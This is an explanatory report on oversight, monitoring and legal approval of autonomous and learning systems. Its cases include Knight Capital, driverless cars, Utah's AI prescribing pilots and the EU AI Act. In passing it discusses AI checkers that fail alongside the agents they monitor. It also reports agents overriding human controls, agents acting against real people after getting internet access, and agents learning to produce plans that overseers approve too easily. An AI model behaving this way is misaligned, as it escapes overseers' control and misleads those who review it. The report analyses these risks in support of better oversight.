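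For a tractor with speed *v*, braking deceleration *a* and a delay *τ* before the brakes act, the clear distance it needs is

d = v × τ + v² / (2a)

Suppose a separate limiter keeps the speed to 3 metres a second, the brakes slow the tractor by 2 metres a second every second, and the delay is 0.2 seconds. The tractor then needs 0.6 + 2.25 = 2.85 metres to stop. If a person walks towards it at 1.5 metres a second during the 1.7 seconds it takes to stop, the gap must be 2.55 metres longer, or 5.4 metres in all. None of these numbers depends on the obstacle detector's threshold, so engineers can verify the braking controller once and let the detector learn after every trip. This makes the design attractive for systems that learn in operation.

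The guarantee holds only for dangers that the check can measure in time. It fails if mud covers the distance sensor or if a worker steps out from behind a pallet two metres ahead. For many systems, nobody can write such a check. For example, no formula separates a coding agent's harmful messages from its useful ones.

Developers can use a second AI model as the checker instead, but Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why this may protect less than it seems to. If the two fail independently in any given situation, the chance that an error occurs and gets past the checker is

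average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the agent and the checker tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose one situation in ten is hard. In hard situations the agent errs half the time and the checker misses half the errors, while in easy ones both rates are 1%. An undetected error then occurs in 2.5% of situations. Each rate averages 5.9%, so multiplying the averages would give only 0.35%, about a seventh of the true figure.

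Models with similar training data probably find the same situations hard. Ghanem cites measurements of correlated errors between pairs of models, but only hypothesises that models that build, defend and attack software all fail together. Conventional program analysers and mathematical proofs can provide an independent check, but only for the kinds of error they cover.

### Automatic halts and safe states

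An automatic halt stops a system when some measurement crosses a limit or an expected signal fails to arrive. With a watchdog timer, for example, a tractor's controller must send a signal every tenth of a second, and the brakes engage if the signals stop. The timer detects a crashed program, but not one that keeps sending signals while driving the tractor towards someone.

Halting a system also requires a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. A tractor can stand still in a yard, but stopping on a railway crossing could cause a collision. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying until it can land. A trading program can stop sending orders, but its owner still holds whatever it has bought. Engineers therefore have to choose a safe state for each situation and make sure the system can reach it even if a sensor or the power fails.

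### Trying out, testing and undoing updates

Engineers can test an update to a system that learns in operation without giving the update control, which they often call shadow mode. On a self-driving tractor, for example, the current version drives while the new one receives the same sensor data and records what it would have done. Engineers then need to examine only the decisions on which the two differ.

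Shadow mode can't show what would have happened if the new version had acted on a different decision. If the tractor braked where the new version would have driven on, the rest of the recording covers only what happened after the tractor braked.

An acceptance test then requires the new version to pass a set of scenes before it takes over. Repetition weakens this safeguard. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the system submits 20 unsafe versions whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

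1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Engineers can make the test stricter as the number of attempts grows, and replace scenes that the system may have adapted to. But new examples of rare dangers are hard to find.

Rollback restores an earlier version when something goes wrong, for instance when near misses exceed a limit. It can't undo an accident, and it works only if someone has chosen a measurement that reveals the problem. If an agent keeps notes in a memory folder, rollback has to restore that folder too. The earlier version must also still be safe to run, which it wasn't at the US broker Knight Capital.

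### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs how one of the firm's programs ran out of control. The program, which followed fixed rules and did not learn, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

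Knight's servers still held a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code meant to replace the function, and reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician didn't install the new code on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

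On 1 August, orders with the marker reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. It no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders to the market after customers had received all their shares. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold a net $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

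From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. While the program kept trading, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where that code was working. Power Peg then started on those servers too.

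The program did not check outgoing orders against incoming ones. Knight had no procedure for halting it when it behaved abnormally, and no company-wide limit that would automatically block orders. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. If the positions grew evenly to their final $6.65 billion, they passed $2 million within the first second. The account also held positions from other sources, so enforcing such a tight limit might have interrupted normal business. At that rate of growth, an enforced limit of $100 million would still have stopped the trading in under a minute.

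Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule. The software failed both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, because it kept trading when there was no longer any reason to trade, and nobody at Knight knew what the eighth server could do. People were watching and could disconnect it, but an automatic limit would have acted far sooner.

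### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank agents by how much of a program's course the AI model determines. At the lowest level the model only produces output. At higher levels it chooses between paths, calls tools and decides which steps to take. A fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Their argument goes roughly like this:

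1. The higher an agent's level, the more control people cede to it.
2. The more control people cede, the greater the risks to people, above all to their safety.
3. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override the controls that people set.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to outweigh these risks, while systems that keep some human control offer a better balance.
5. Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

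The first premise is close to true by definition. To support the second, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and product marketing against fourteen values, such as privacy, accuracy and safety. They argue, for example, that an error in one step can spread through the rest, and that an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. For several values, including efficiency, they found benefits as well as risks. They gave reasons for the risks they listed but did not measure them. The second premise is false as a general law, since Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But the cars don't write their own code, so they aren't a counterexample to the conclusion.

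The third premise is the most convincing. At the lower levels, developers decide which code an agent can use, so they can block whole classes of action in advance. An agent that writes new code can act in ways the developers didn't foresee. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's agents acted against real people after specialists had given them internet access, which supports this premise.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Ghanem cites the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The rules forbade human involvement, and the competing systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. Mitchell and colleagues could fairly reply that the contest confined these systems, so they weren't fully autonomous. But their argument would then be against agents without limits, whether or not anyone is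 watching them. It would hardly apply to a coding agent that works overnight on an isolated copy of a project, even though that agent runs new code with no supervisor.

Mitchell and colleagues also point to a false warning in 1980 that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Human judgement helped, but it depended on having a second source of information.

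### How well people supervise machines

The fourth premise also assumes that people reduce the risk when they keep some control. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that call for human oversight and found little evidence behind them. People tend to follow incorrect automated advice and override correct advice. London police using live facial recognition judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Explaining an algorithm's advice can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. But staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

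In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and expect to get the strengths of both. The combination has its own problems, such as handovers and divided attention. The scholars recommend regulating the human and machine as one system and deciding what the person is there to do. Correcting errors requires different skills and conditions from treating an applicant with dignity or taking the blame.

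In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each supervise a coding agent on six programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it and question the agent. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

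Experience with AI agents made no difference, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the success rate rose from 28% to 51%. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These last two groups are very small. Most participants were young programmers of intermediate skill, so professional reviewers may well do better. On the other hand, a third of the tasks had a hidden defect, and supervisors of a more reliable agent would have less reason to keep looking.

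Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice doing it themselves, so they become worse at judging it. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve. Research on other kinds of automation supports the claim about skill loss. The prediction about training is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on AI oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, so nobody knows how well these results apply to ordinary workplaces.

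Overseers also need more than attention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that successful error detection depends on detectable errors, overseers who can identify them and interventions that work. Knight's staff saw that something was wrong, but their intervention made it worse. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that human oversight often fails for reasons outside the supervisor's control, and that the law may then make the supervisor a scapegoat.

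A poor supervisor can reduce the errors that get through, but this benefit can disappear if an organisation relies on the supervisor to justify using a less reliable agent. If supervisors catch 39% of an agent's errors, 61% get through. Since 1 / 0.61 is about 1.64, an agent that makes 64% more errors cancels the whole benefit. Green's deeper objection to oversight policies is that they create a false sense of security, so governments adopt algorithms that they would otherwise have had to fix or reject.

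### If both are right

If Mitchell and colleagues are right that agents without limits are too dangerous, and Green is right that supervisors can't be relied on to correct them, then adding a supervisor doesn't make a dangerous agent acceptable. Developers should first estimate the possible harm with no supervisor, counting only the limits, takeover controllers and halts that work automatically. They can then lower that estimate as far as the evidence of the supervisor's effectiveness supports. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest getting such evidence by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the supervisor catches.

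People would do more of their work before the system runs. Green wants government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. That would help with tracing, because someone would have to understand the system well enough to defend it.

While the system runs, human approval makes most sense for a few actions that a person has the time and information to judge. Ghanem proposes sorting actions by their consequences, reversibility, urgency, ease of verification and exposure to attack. Deleting a customer database is serious, hard to reverse and rarely urgent, so a coding agent should wait for a person to approve it. Emergency braking can't wait for approval, so the tractor needs a verified controller.

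Some actions are serious and irreversible, happen too fast for a person to judge, and cannot be controlled by any limit or check that engineers know how to build. Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion holds for systems that have to take such actions. The evidence on supervisors strengthens it, because adding a person on the loop would not make these systems safe.

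## Where the law lets a machine act without a person

Lawmakers have mostly regulated systems that act without a person in three ways. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Data protection law gives individuals a right against decisions that software makes alone. Under vehicle law and a medical experiment in Utah, companies can get a license to run a system with nobody in charge of each action.

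### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are safety components of products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Others are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness or selecting job applicants. A coding agent that writes ordinary software normally falls into neither group, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it, however long it runs unattended.

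The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that it "can be effectively overseen" by people while it is in use. The oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, which uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

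- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

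Nothing in the list requires anyone to approve an action beforehand. "Can be overseen" means that the design must make oversight possible, not that someone must oversee each action. The Act also tells providers to match oversight to the level of autonomy, which would be odd if autonomous operation were unlawful. The best argument that the Act permits operation off the loop is that the legislators explicitly required human confirmation for only one kind of system, those that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Under the last paragraph of Article 14, a deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

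The opposite reading relies on the word "effectively". A stop button doesn't make oversight effective if the harm is done before anyone can press it. The overseer must be able to override the output "in any particular situation", which seems to mean every case. Oversight must also be possible during use, so reading the logs a month later wouldn't be enough. On this view, the link to autonomy means a more autonomous system needs more supervision.

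Much of the disagreement disappears if we ask whether people must oversee the system or each of its actions. Suppose a bank's software refuses 200 loan applications a day, and each refusal takes effect without anyone's approval. A trained employee watches the refusal rate, can suspend the software and can reverse any refusal. This arrangement probably complies, because someone oversees the system and the word "reverse" in the law implies that an overseer may act after the output. Running the same software with nobody assigned to oversee it would breach Article 26.

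Fast, irreversible actions are harder to reconcile with the requirement for human oversight. Software that must close a valve in a gas network within a twentieth of a second can't wait for a person. The strict reading would forbid it, although waiting would make an explosion more likely and the purpose of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks. A court should therefore accept verified automatic limits for such actions, provided that people can still shut the system down. The Act's introductory text supports this, since the oversight measures it mentions include built-in constraints that the system cannot override. The argument doesn't apply to systems that act fast only because waiting would cost money.

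### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Courts have had no occasion to choose between these readings, because Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026 and those for products in August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed both, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the dates for Articles 14 and 26 are:

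| High-risk systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products and their safety components, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were in use or on the market before the rules applied | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems on the market or in use when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs loan software in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to comply with Article 14.

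Article 14 doesn't apply to driverless cars, because only a few of the Act's provisions cover vehicles and the other products in Section B of Annex I. The law firm Osborne Clarke set out the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The omnibus also moved machinery, which probably includes the freight-yard tractor, into Section B. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

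Machinery law is stricter than Article 14 in one respect. From January 2027 the EU's Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines, "where relevant", to have a function that informs a remote supervisor and lets them stop the machine. The machine must not be able to operate while that function is off. A manufacturer would find it hard to sell a new autonomous tractor that nobody monitors, unless it could show that supervision wasn't relevant. Even with a supervisor, the tractor would have to brake by itself for a worker who steps out just ahead of it.

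### A right against purely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, concerns the person on the receiving end. It covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. A company or authority may take such decisions only in three situations:

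- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it, with suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. European data protection authorities don't let organisations avoid the rule by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

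A company could still try to avoid Article 22 by dividing the work with another company. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan and sells it to lenders. After a lender rejected an applicant because of a score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it had merely prepared a decision that the lender took.

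The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody could give the applicant a proper answer, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the lender wouldn't know how the score was produced. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The judgment partly closes the gap Binns and Veale described, in which automated sorting early in a process escapes the rule.

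The Court gave no percentage for "strongly". If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score in effect determines the outcome, but it probably doesn't if the bank refuses 55 after looking at their income and savings. Cases in between depend on evidence about what lenders do. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the software used their data, and that handing over a formula wouldn't be enough.

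Article 22 therefore allows software to make many decisions without a person and provides for a person to review them afterwards. Its weakness is that most people have to ask for that review. If software wrongly refuses loans to 300 applicants, 5% of them appeal, and the reviewer corrects 40% of the errors appealed, six of the 300 get their loans.

In the EU, the bank's loan software will usually fall under both articles. The same employee could oversee the software and hear the appeals, but the two tasks reveal different errors. An employee overseeing the software may see from the refusal rate that it has begun to reject everyone from one district, which a single appeal is unlikely to reveal. The refusal rate would never show that the software used the wrong income for one applicant, but an appeal may.

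The omnibus of July 2026 did not change Article 22, since it amended only the AI Act and the EU's aviation and machinery regulations. A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would rewrite the article to allow an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken the same decision. Without that change, a bank could rarely rely on the contract exception under a strict reading of "necessary", because it can nearly always employ someone to assess loans.

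The UK went further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the general ban in Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR with a general permission. Companies may make significant decisions by software alone on most of the usual legal grounds, including their own legitimate interests, unless they use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A letting agency could screen tenants automatically without showing that this is necessary for a contract. Companies must inform the person and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify in regulations what that means.

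This seems a reasonable exchange where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, since the old exceptions often led companies to collect consent that applicants had little choice but to give. But the UK now relies almost entirely on appeals, which may come too late to help a tenant.

### Approval for cars with nobody driving

A right to contest a decision cannot protect a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, so vehicle law puts most of the human judgement before the journey. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

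The UN rules on automated driving systems come in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale. Countries that apply it are bound by it and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has the same technical basis but is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a non-binding template that each country can choose whether to adopt.

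No. 185 is not in force yet. In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, later than UN News expected in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which put the wait at about a month. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

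The UN rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task within a defined operating domain, including some that need a person ready to take over. The manufacturer must describe that domain by its geography, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets out the main duties in the January draft.

The manufacturer must run a safety management system, which sets out procedures and responsibilities for finding and dealing with hazards. The system must operate from development until after the cars are on the road, and internal and external auditors check it periodically.

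It must also present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is free from unreasonable risk. For the freeway construction zones that caused Waymo's trouble in California, one part might look like this:

- **Claim:** the car does not enter lanes closed for construction.
- **Argument:** it recognises cones, barriers and signs early enough to change lanes, and stops safely if it can't tell which lane is open.
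- **Evidence:** results from simulated closures, track tests and trials on real roads, including the failures.

The authority can challenge any part of this. It might ask whether the simulations included a closure with half the cones knocked over, and whether they predicted what happened on the track. It can require demonstrations, audits or more tests.

Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authority. Each car must record safety data in a retrievable form.

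This approach responds to Kalra and Paddock's 2016 point that no company can drive far enough before a launch to prove a low death rate. The safety case relies on reasoning and tests instead, and monitoring then shows whether the reasoning was right. Crashes are rare, so regulators also want earlier signals. According to a summary on the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, a European Commission paper from October 2026 tested possible signals on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

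The rules set no numerical limit for risk. The draft provides that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which nobody can guarantee, and otherwise leaves the authority to judge what risk is unreasonable. The system is held to the standard of a competent and careful human driver. Being safer than the average driver isn't enough, because that average includes drunk drivers.

A numerical safety limit would have its own problems, because no one could test a limit on deaths before launch, and a limit on minor crashes could reward a car that drives timidly and blocks ambulances. Without a limit, though, two authorities could examine the same safety case and disagree, and a manufacturer needs only one approval for the countries that apply No. 185. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether authorities that receive another country's approval would also have certain powers in the draft.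 The British representative replied that the provision concerned only the authority that grants the approval, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Much therefore depends on the skill of the first examiner. In November 2026 the drafters submitted a guidance document, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that is meant to make authorities apply the rules consistently.

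Some gaps remain in the rules. Britain has asked its partners to consider new requirements for what a car must do when it expects help from remote staff and doesn't get it. Japan has raised the concern that investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash when a car uses a single AI model for everything from seeing to steering. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, called the rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

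American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety rule covers automated driving. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that if the United States decides it can't incorporate the global regulation, it must tell the UN forum why. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not adopt the regulation. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead and is taking comments until July 2027. Meanwhile, states decide where driverless cars may operate, which is why California could take Waymo off its freeways without affecting other states.

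### "No user in charge" in the UK

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes close to defining "off the loop" in law. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody monitors the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car whose remote operator watches the road, ready to brake, would not meet this definition, however well its software drives.

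The government may authorise a vehicle for self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act distinguishes two kinds of journey. On some, a "user-in-charge" sits in the vehicle and may have to take over if the vehicle gives enough warning. On a "no-user-in-charge" journey, anyone on board is just a passenger.

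Two roles replace the driver. A company known as the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. A licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey, such as the car stopping in a tunnel. One company can hold both roles.

The Act therefore allows a dangerous machine that no person could stop in time, which the strict reading of Article 14 would forbid. In return, a company must show before the first trip that the vehicle is safe enough, and the regulator can demand information, impose fines, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. This is probably the better approach for actions too fast for human supervision, because requiring a supervisor would mostly result in one who can't help. The approach needs a regulator able to judge the evidence. In 2025 the government planned to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of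 2027.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah licenses medical AI in stages, reducing the physician's involvement at each one. A state office can suspend certain rules for a company that wants to test an AI service. In October 2026 it let Nolla Health use AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. This is one of three new pilots in the state, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The other two cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

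The software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm it can do. As Bruce reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), oversight changes with the number of patients:

| Patients | What the physician does | Position for each prescription |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | approves every prescription before it is issued | in the loop |
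| 101 to 500 | reviews every decision afterwards | off the loop, with a later check |
| from 501 | checks a weekly sample | off the loop, mostly unchecked |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months from the launch. It covers only the use described in Nolla's proposal and safety protocol, and states that it is not an endorsement. Patients who are physically harmed can still seek remedies under laws the agreement doesn't waive.

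The evidence for moving to the next stage has to come from the physicians' reviews, because a count of patients doesn't by itself show that the prescriptions were right. The state described a test based on results for an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Members of Utah's medical board feared that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), explains that physicians approve every renewal in the first phase. When a physician's decision differs from the software's, reviewers analyse the case and score its risk by an established academic procedure. Doctronic must show consistent safety before the second phase, in which a clinician reviews each prescription soon after the software issues it.

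Doctronic's first phase covers 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and about 10% of later prescriptions go to a random safety review, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by class is sensible, because a good record with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence of how well the system will handle antidepressants.

How much can such numbers support? By the 3/n rule, 100 prescriptions without an error put the error rate below 3% with 95% confidence, 250 put it below 1.2% and 500 below 0.6%. That assumes the physicians notice every error. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who supervised a coding agent fixed only 39% of its hidden defects. If physicians caught the same share, 100 apparently clean prescriptions would support only a limit of

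3 / (0.39 × 100) ≈ 7.7%

and 500 would support about 1.5%. Physicians who check a short list of acne creams may well do much better, but nobody should assume so. Utah could find out with the kind of planted errors that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest.

These limits may be acceptable for acne, where a wrong cream usually means irritated skin and another appointment, but they would be far too loose for drugs that can kill. Sampling also doesn't protect the patients outside the sample. If 1% of 1,000 renewals are wrong, a 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten errors, but on average it misses nine of them.

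In Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello argues that the Doctronic pilot deserves serious analysis, partly because rural areas lack doctors. But she finds little information on how well the system performs and no plan for an independent evaluation. She also notes that patients who skip a renewal visit lose a chance to get preventive care, and a physician who checks only whether the prescription was correct would not record that loss as an error.

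## When a changed system needs new approval

The results of Doctronic's prescribing pilot in Utah describe the version of the software that the physicians checked. A safety case for a driverless car and a bank's assessment of its loan software also each describe one particular system. If such a system then changes itself enough, it becomes one that nobody has approved, and regulators have to decide how much change requires new approval.

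Approval procedures developed mostly for products that stay the same. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes US medical device review as evaluating a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will remain largely unchanged.

Comparing old and new parameters is too strict a test of whether a product is still the same one. By that test the learning tractor would be a new product after its first needless stop, when its braking threshold rises from 0.300 to 0.301. Comparing purposes is too lenient, because the tractor would still pull trailers with a threshold of 0.80. What matters is whether the evidence behind the approval still applies, and that evidence expires as the policy moves away from the tested one. Regulators can respond in three ways:

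- **Forbid learning in operation.** The approved version runs until people release another, and the authority reviews each significant release.
- **Approve a range of change in advance.** The system may change itself within limits that somebody assessed before it went into use.
- **Approve the learning process and monitor the results.** The authority examines how the system learns and how the manufacturer controls it, then relies on data from use.

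### Substantial modification in the AI Act

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act approves a range of change in advance and adds some monitoring. Article 3(23), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke sets out, defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating that a system meets the Act's requirements.
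2. It affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if its present user keeps it and nobody sells it again. Recital 128, in the Act's introductory text, treats the changed system as a "new AI system". It gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of such changes.

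Article 43(4) has an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if they "have been pre-determined by the provider" at the first assessment and appear in the technical documentation. Article 13(3)(c) also requires the provider to list these changes in the instructions for use, so that a bank or hospital using the system knows what may change.

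Under Article 15(4), providers must also design a system that continues to learn so as to eliminate or reduce the risk of biased feedback loops. This matters for loan software that learns from repayments, because it gets repayment data only on people who received loans. If it wrongly turns down everyone in one district, it never gets the data that would correct the error. The provider could have it approve a small random share of the applications it would otherwise refuse. Some of those loans would not be repaid, but the results would show how many good borrowers the software is missing.

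Finally, providers must monitor their systems after sale, which Recital 155 treats as key to dealing with the risks of continued learning.

For most of the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring and hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A company that sells loan software therefore both decides which changes are permitted and checks them. An authority can challenge the result later, but nobody outside the company has to agree to it first. Where an outside body does issue a certificate, it lasts at most five years for products and four for Annex III uses, so a system that has drifted is reassessed when the certificate expires. Self-assessed loan software has no certificate, so no expiry date prompts a reassessment.

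### How exactly a provider must describe the changes

The technical documentation must describe the planned changes in detail, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how much detail is enough. For the tractor, the provider could give a range of values, such as a threshold between 0.10 and 0.40, but nobody can usefully do that for a model with millions of parameters.

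The provider of such a model could instead commit to a performance limit, for example by running a new version only if wrong refusals stay below 6% on a fixed test, both overall and in every age group. Or it could describe only the method, for example that the model adjusts its parameters after each repayment.

Describing the method alone should not be enough. The exception covers changes to the system "and its performance", and the same method can lead to good or poor performance depending on the data. Recital 128 requires the provider to have assessed the changes, a condition missing from Article 43(4), and nobody can assess an unlimited range of changes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, also concludes that learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

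Whether a performance limit is enough is less certain. A strict lawyer could object that such a limit rules out some changes without determining which ones will happen. But the exception would then cover only systems as simple as the tractor, and the legislators wrote it for continuously learning systems in general. A limit that testers can check, with automatic rejection of any version that fails, seems a sensible minimum.

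An open-ended agent fits the scheme worst. No single test covers everything it might do, and the notes in its memory folder can change its behaviour. CERRE adds that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare them with. An agent working across a company's software might start helping to rank job applicants, a high-risk use, even if nobody decided to deploy it for that. The Act does not make clear who would then be responsible as the provider.

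Even with ordinary updates, it can be hard to tell whether a system has been substantially modified. CERRE imagines a retailer that buys software assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it with attendance records and video analysis to decide promotions, that is probably a substantial modification, and the retailer would become the provider of the modified system, with a provider's duties. It is much less clear what happens if the retailer retrains the model on the past year's applications or lowers the shortlist cut-off in the settings, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

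In another of CERRE's examples, one hospital system scores each patient's risk before surgery and another uses the score to set its alarms on the ward. The vendor recalibrates the risk score under a plan it declared in advance. The alarm software is unchanged, but it now receives different inputs from those in its tests and may work less well. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, yet the combination may be more dangerous.

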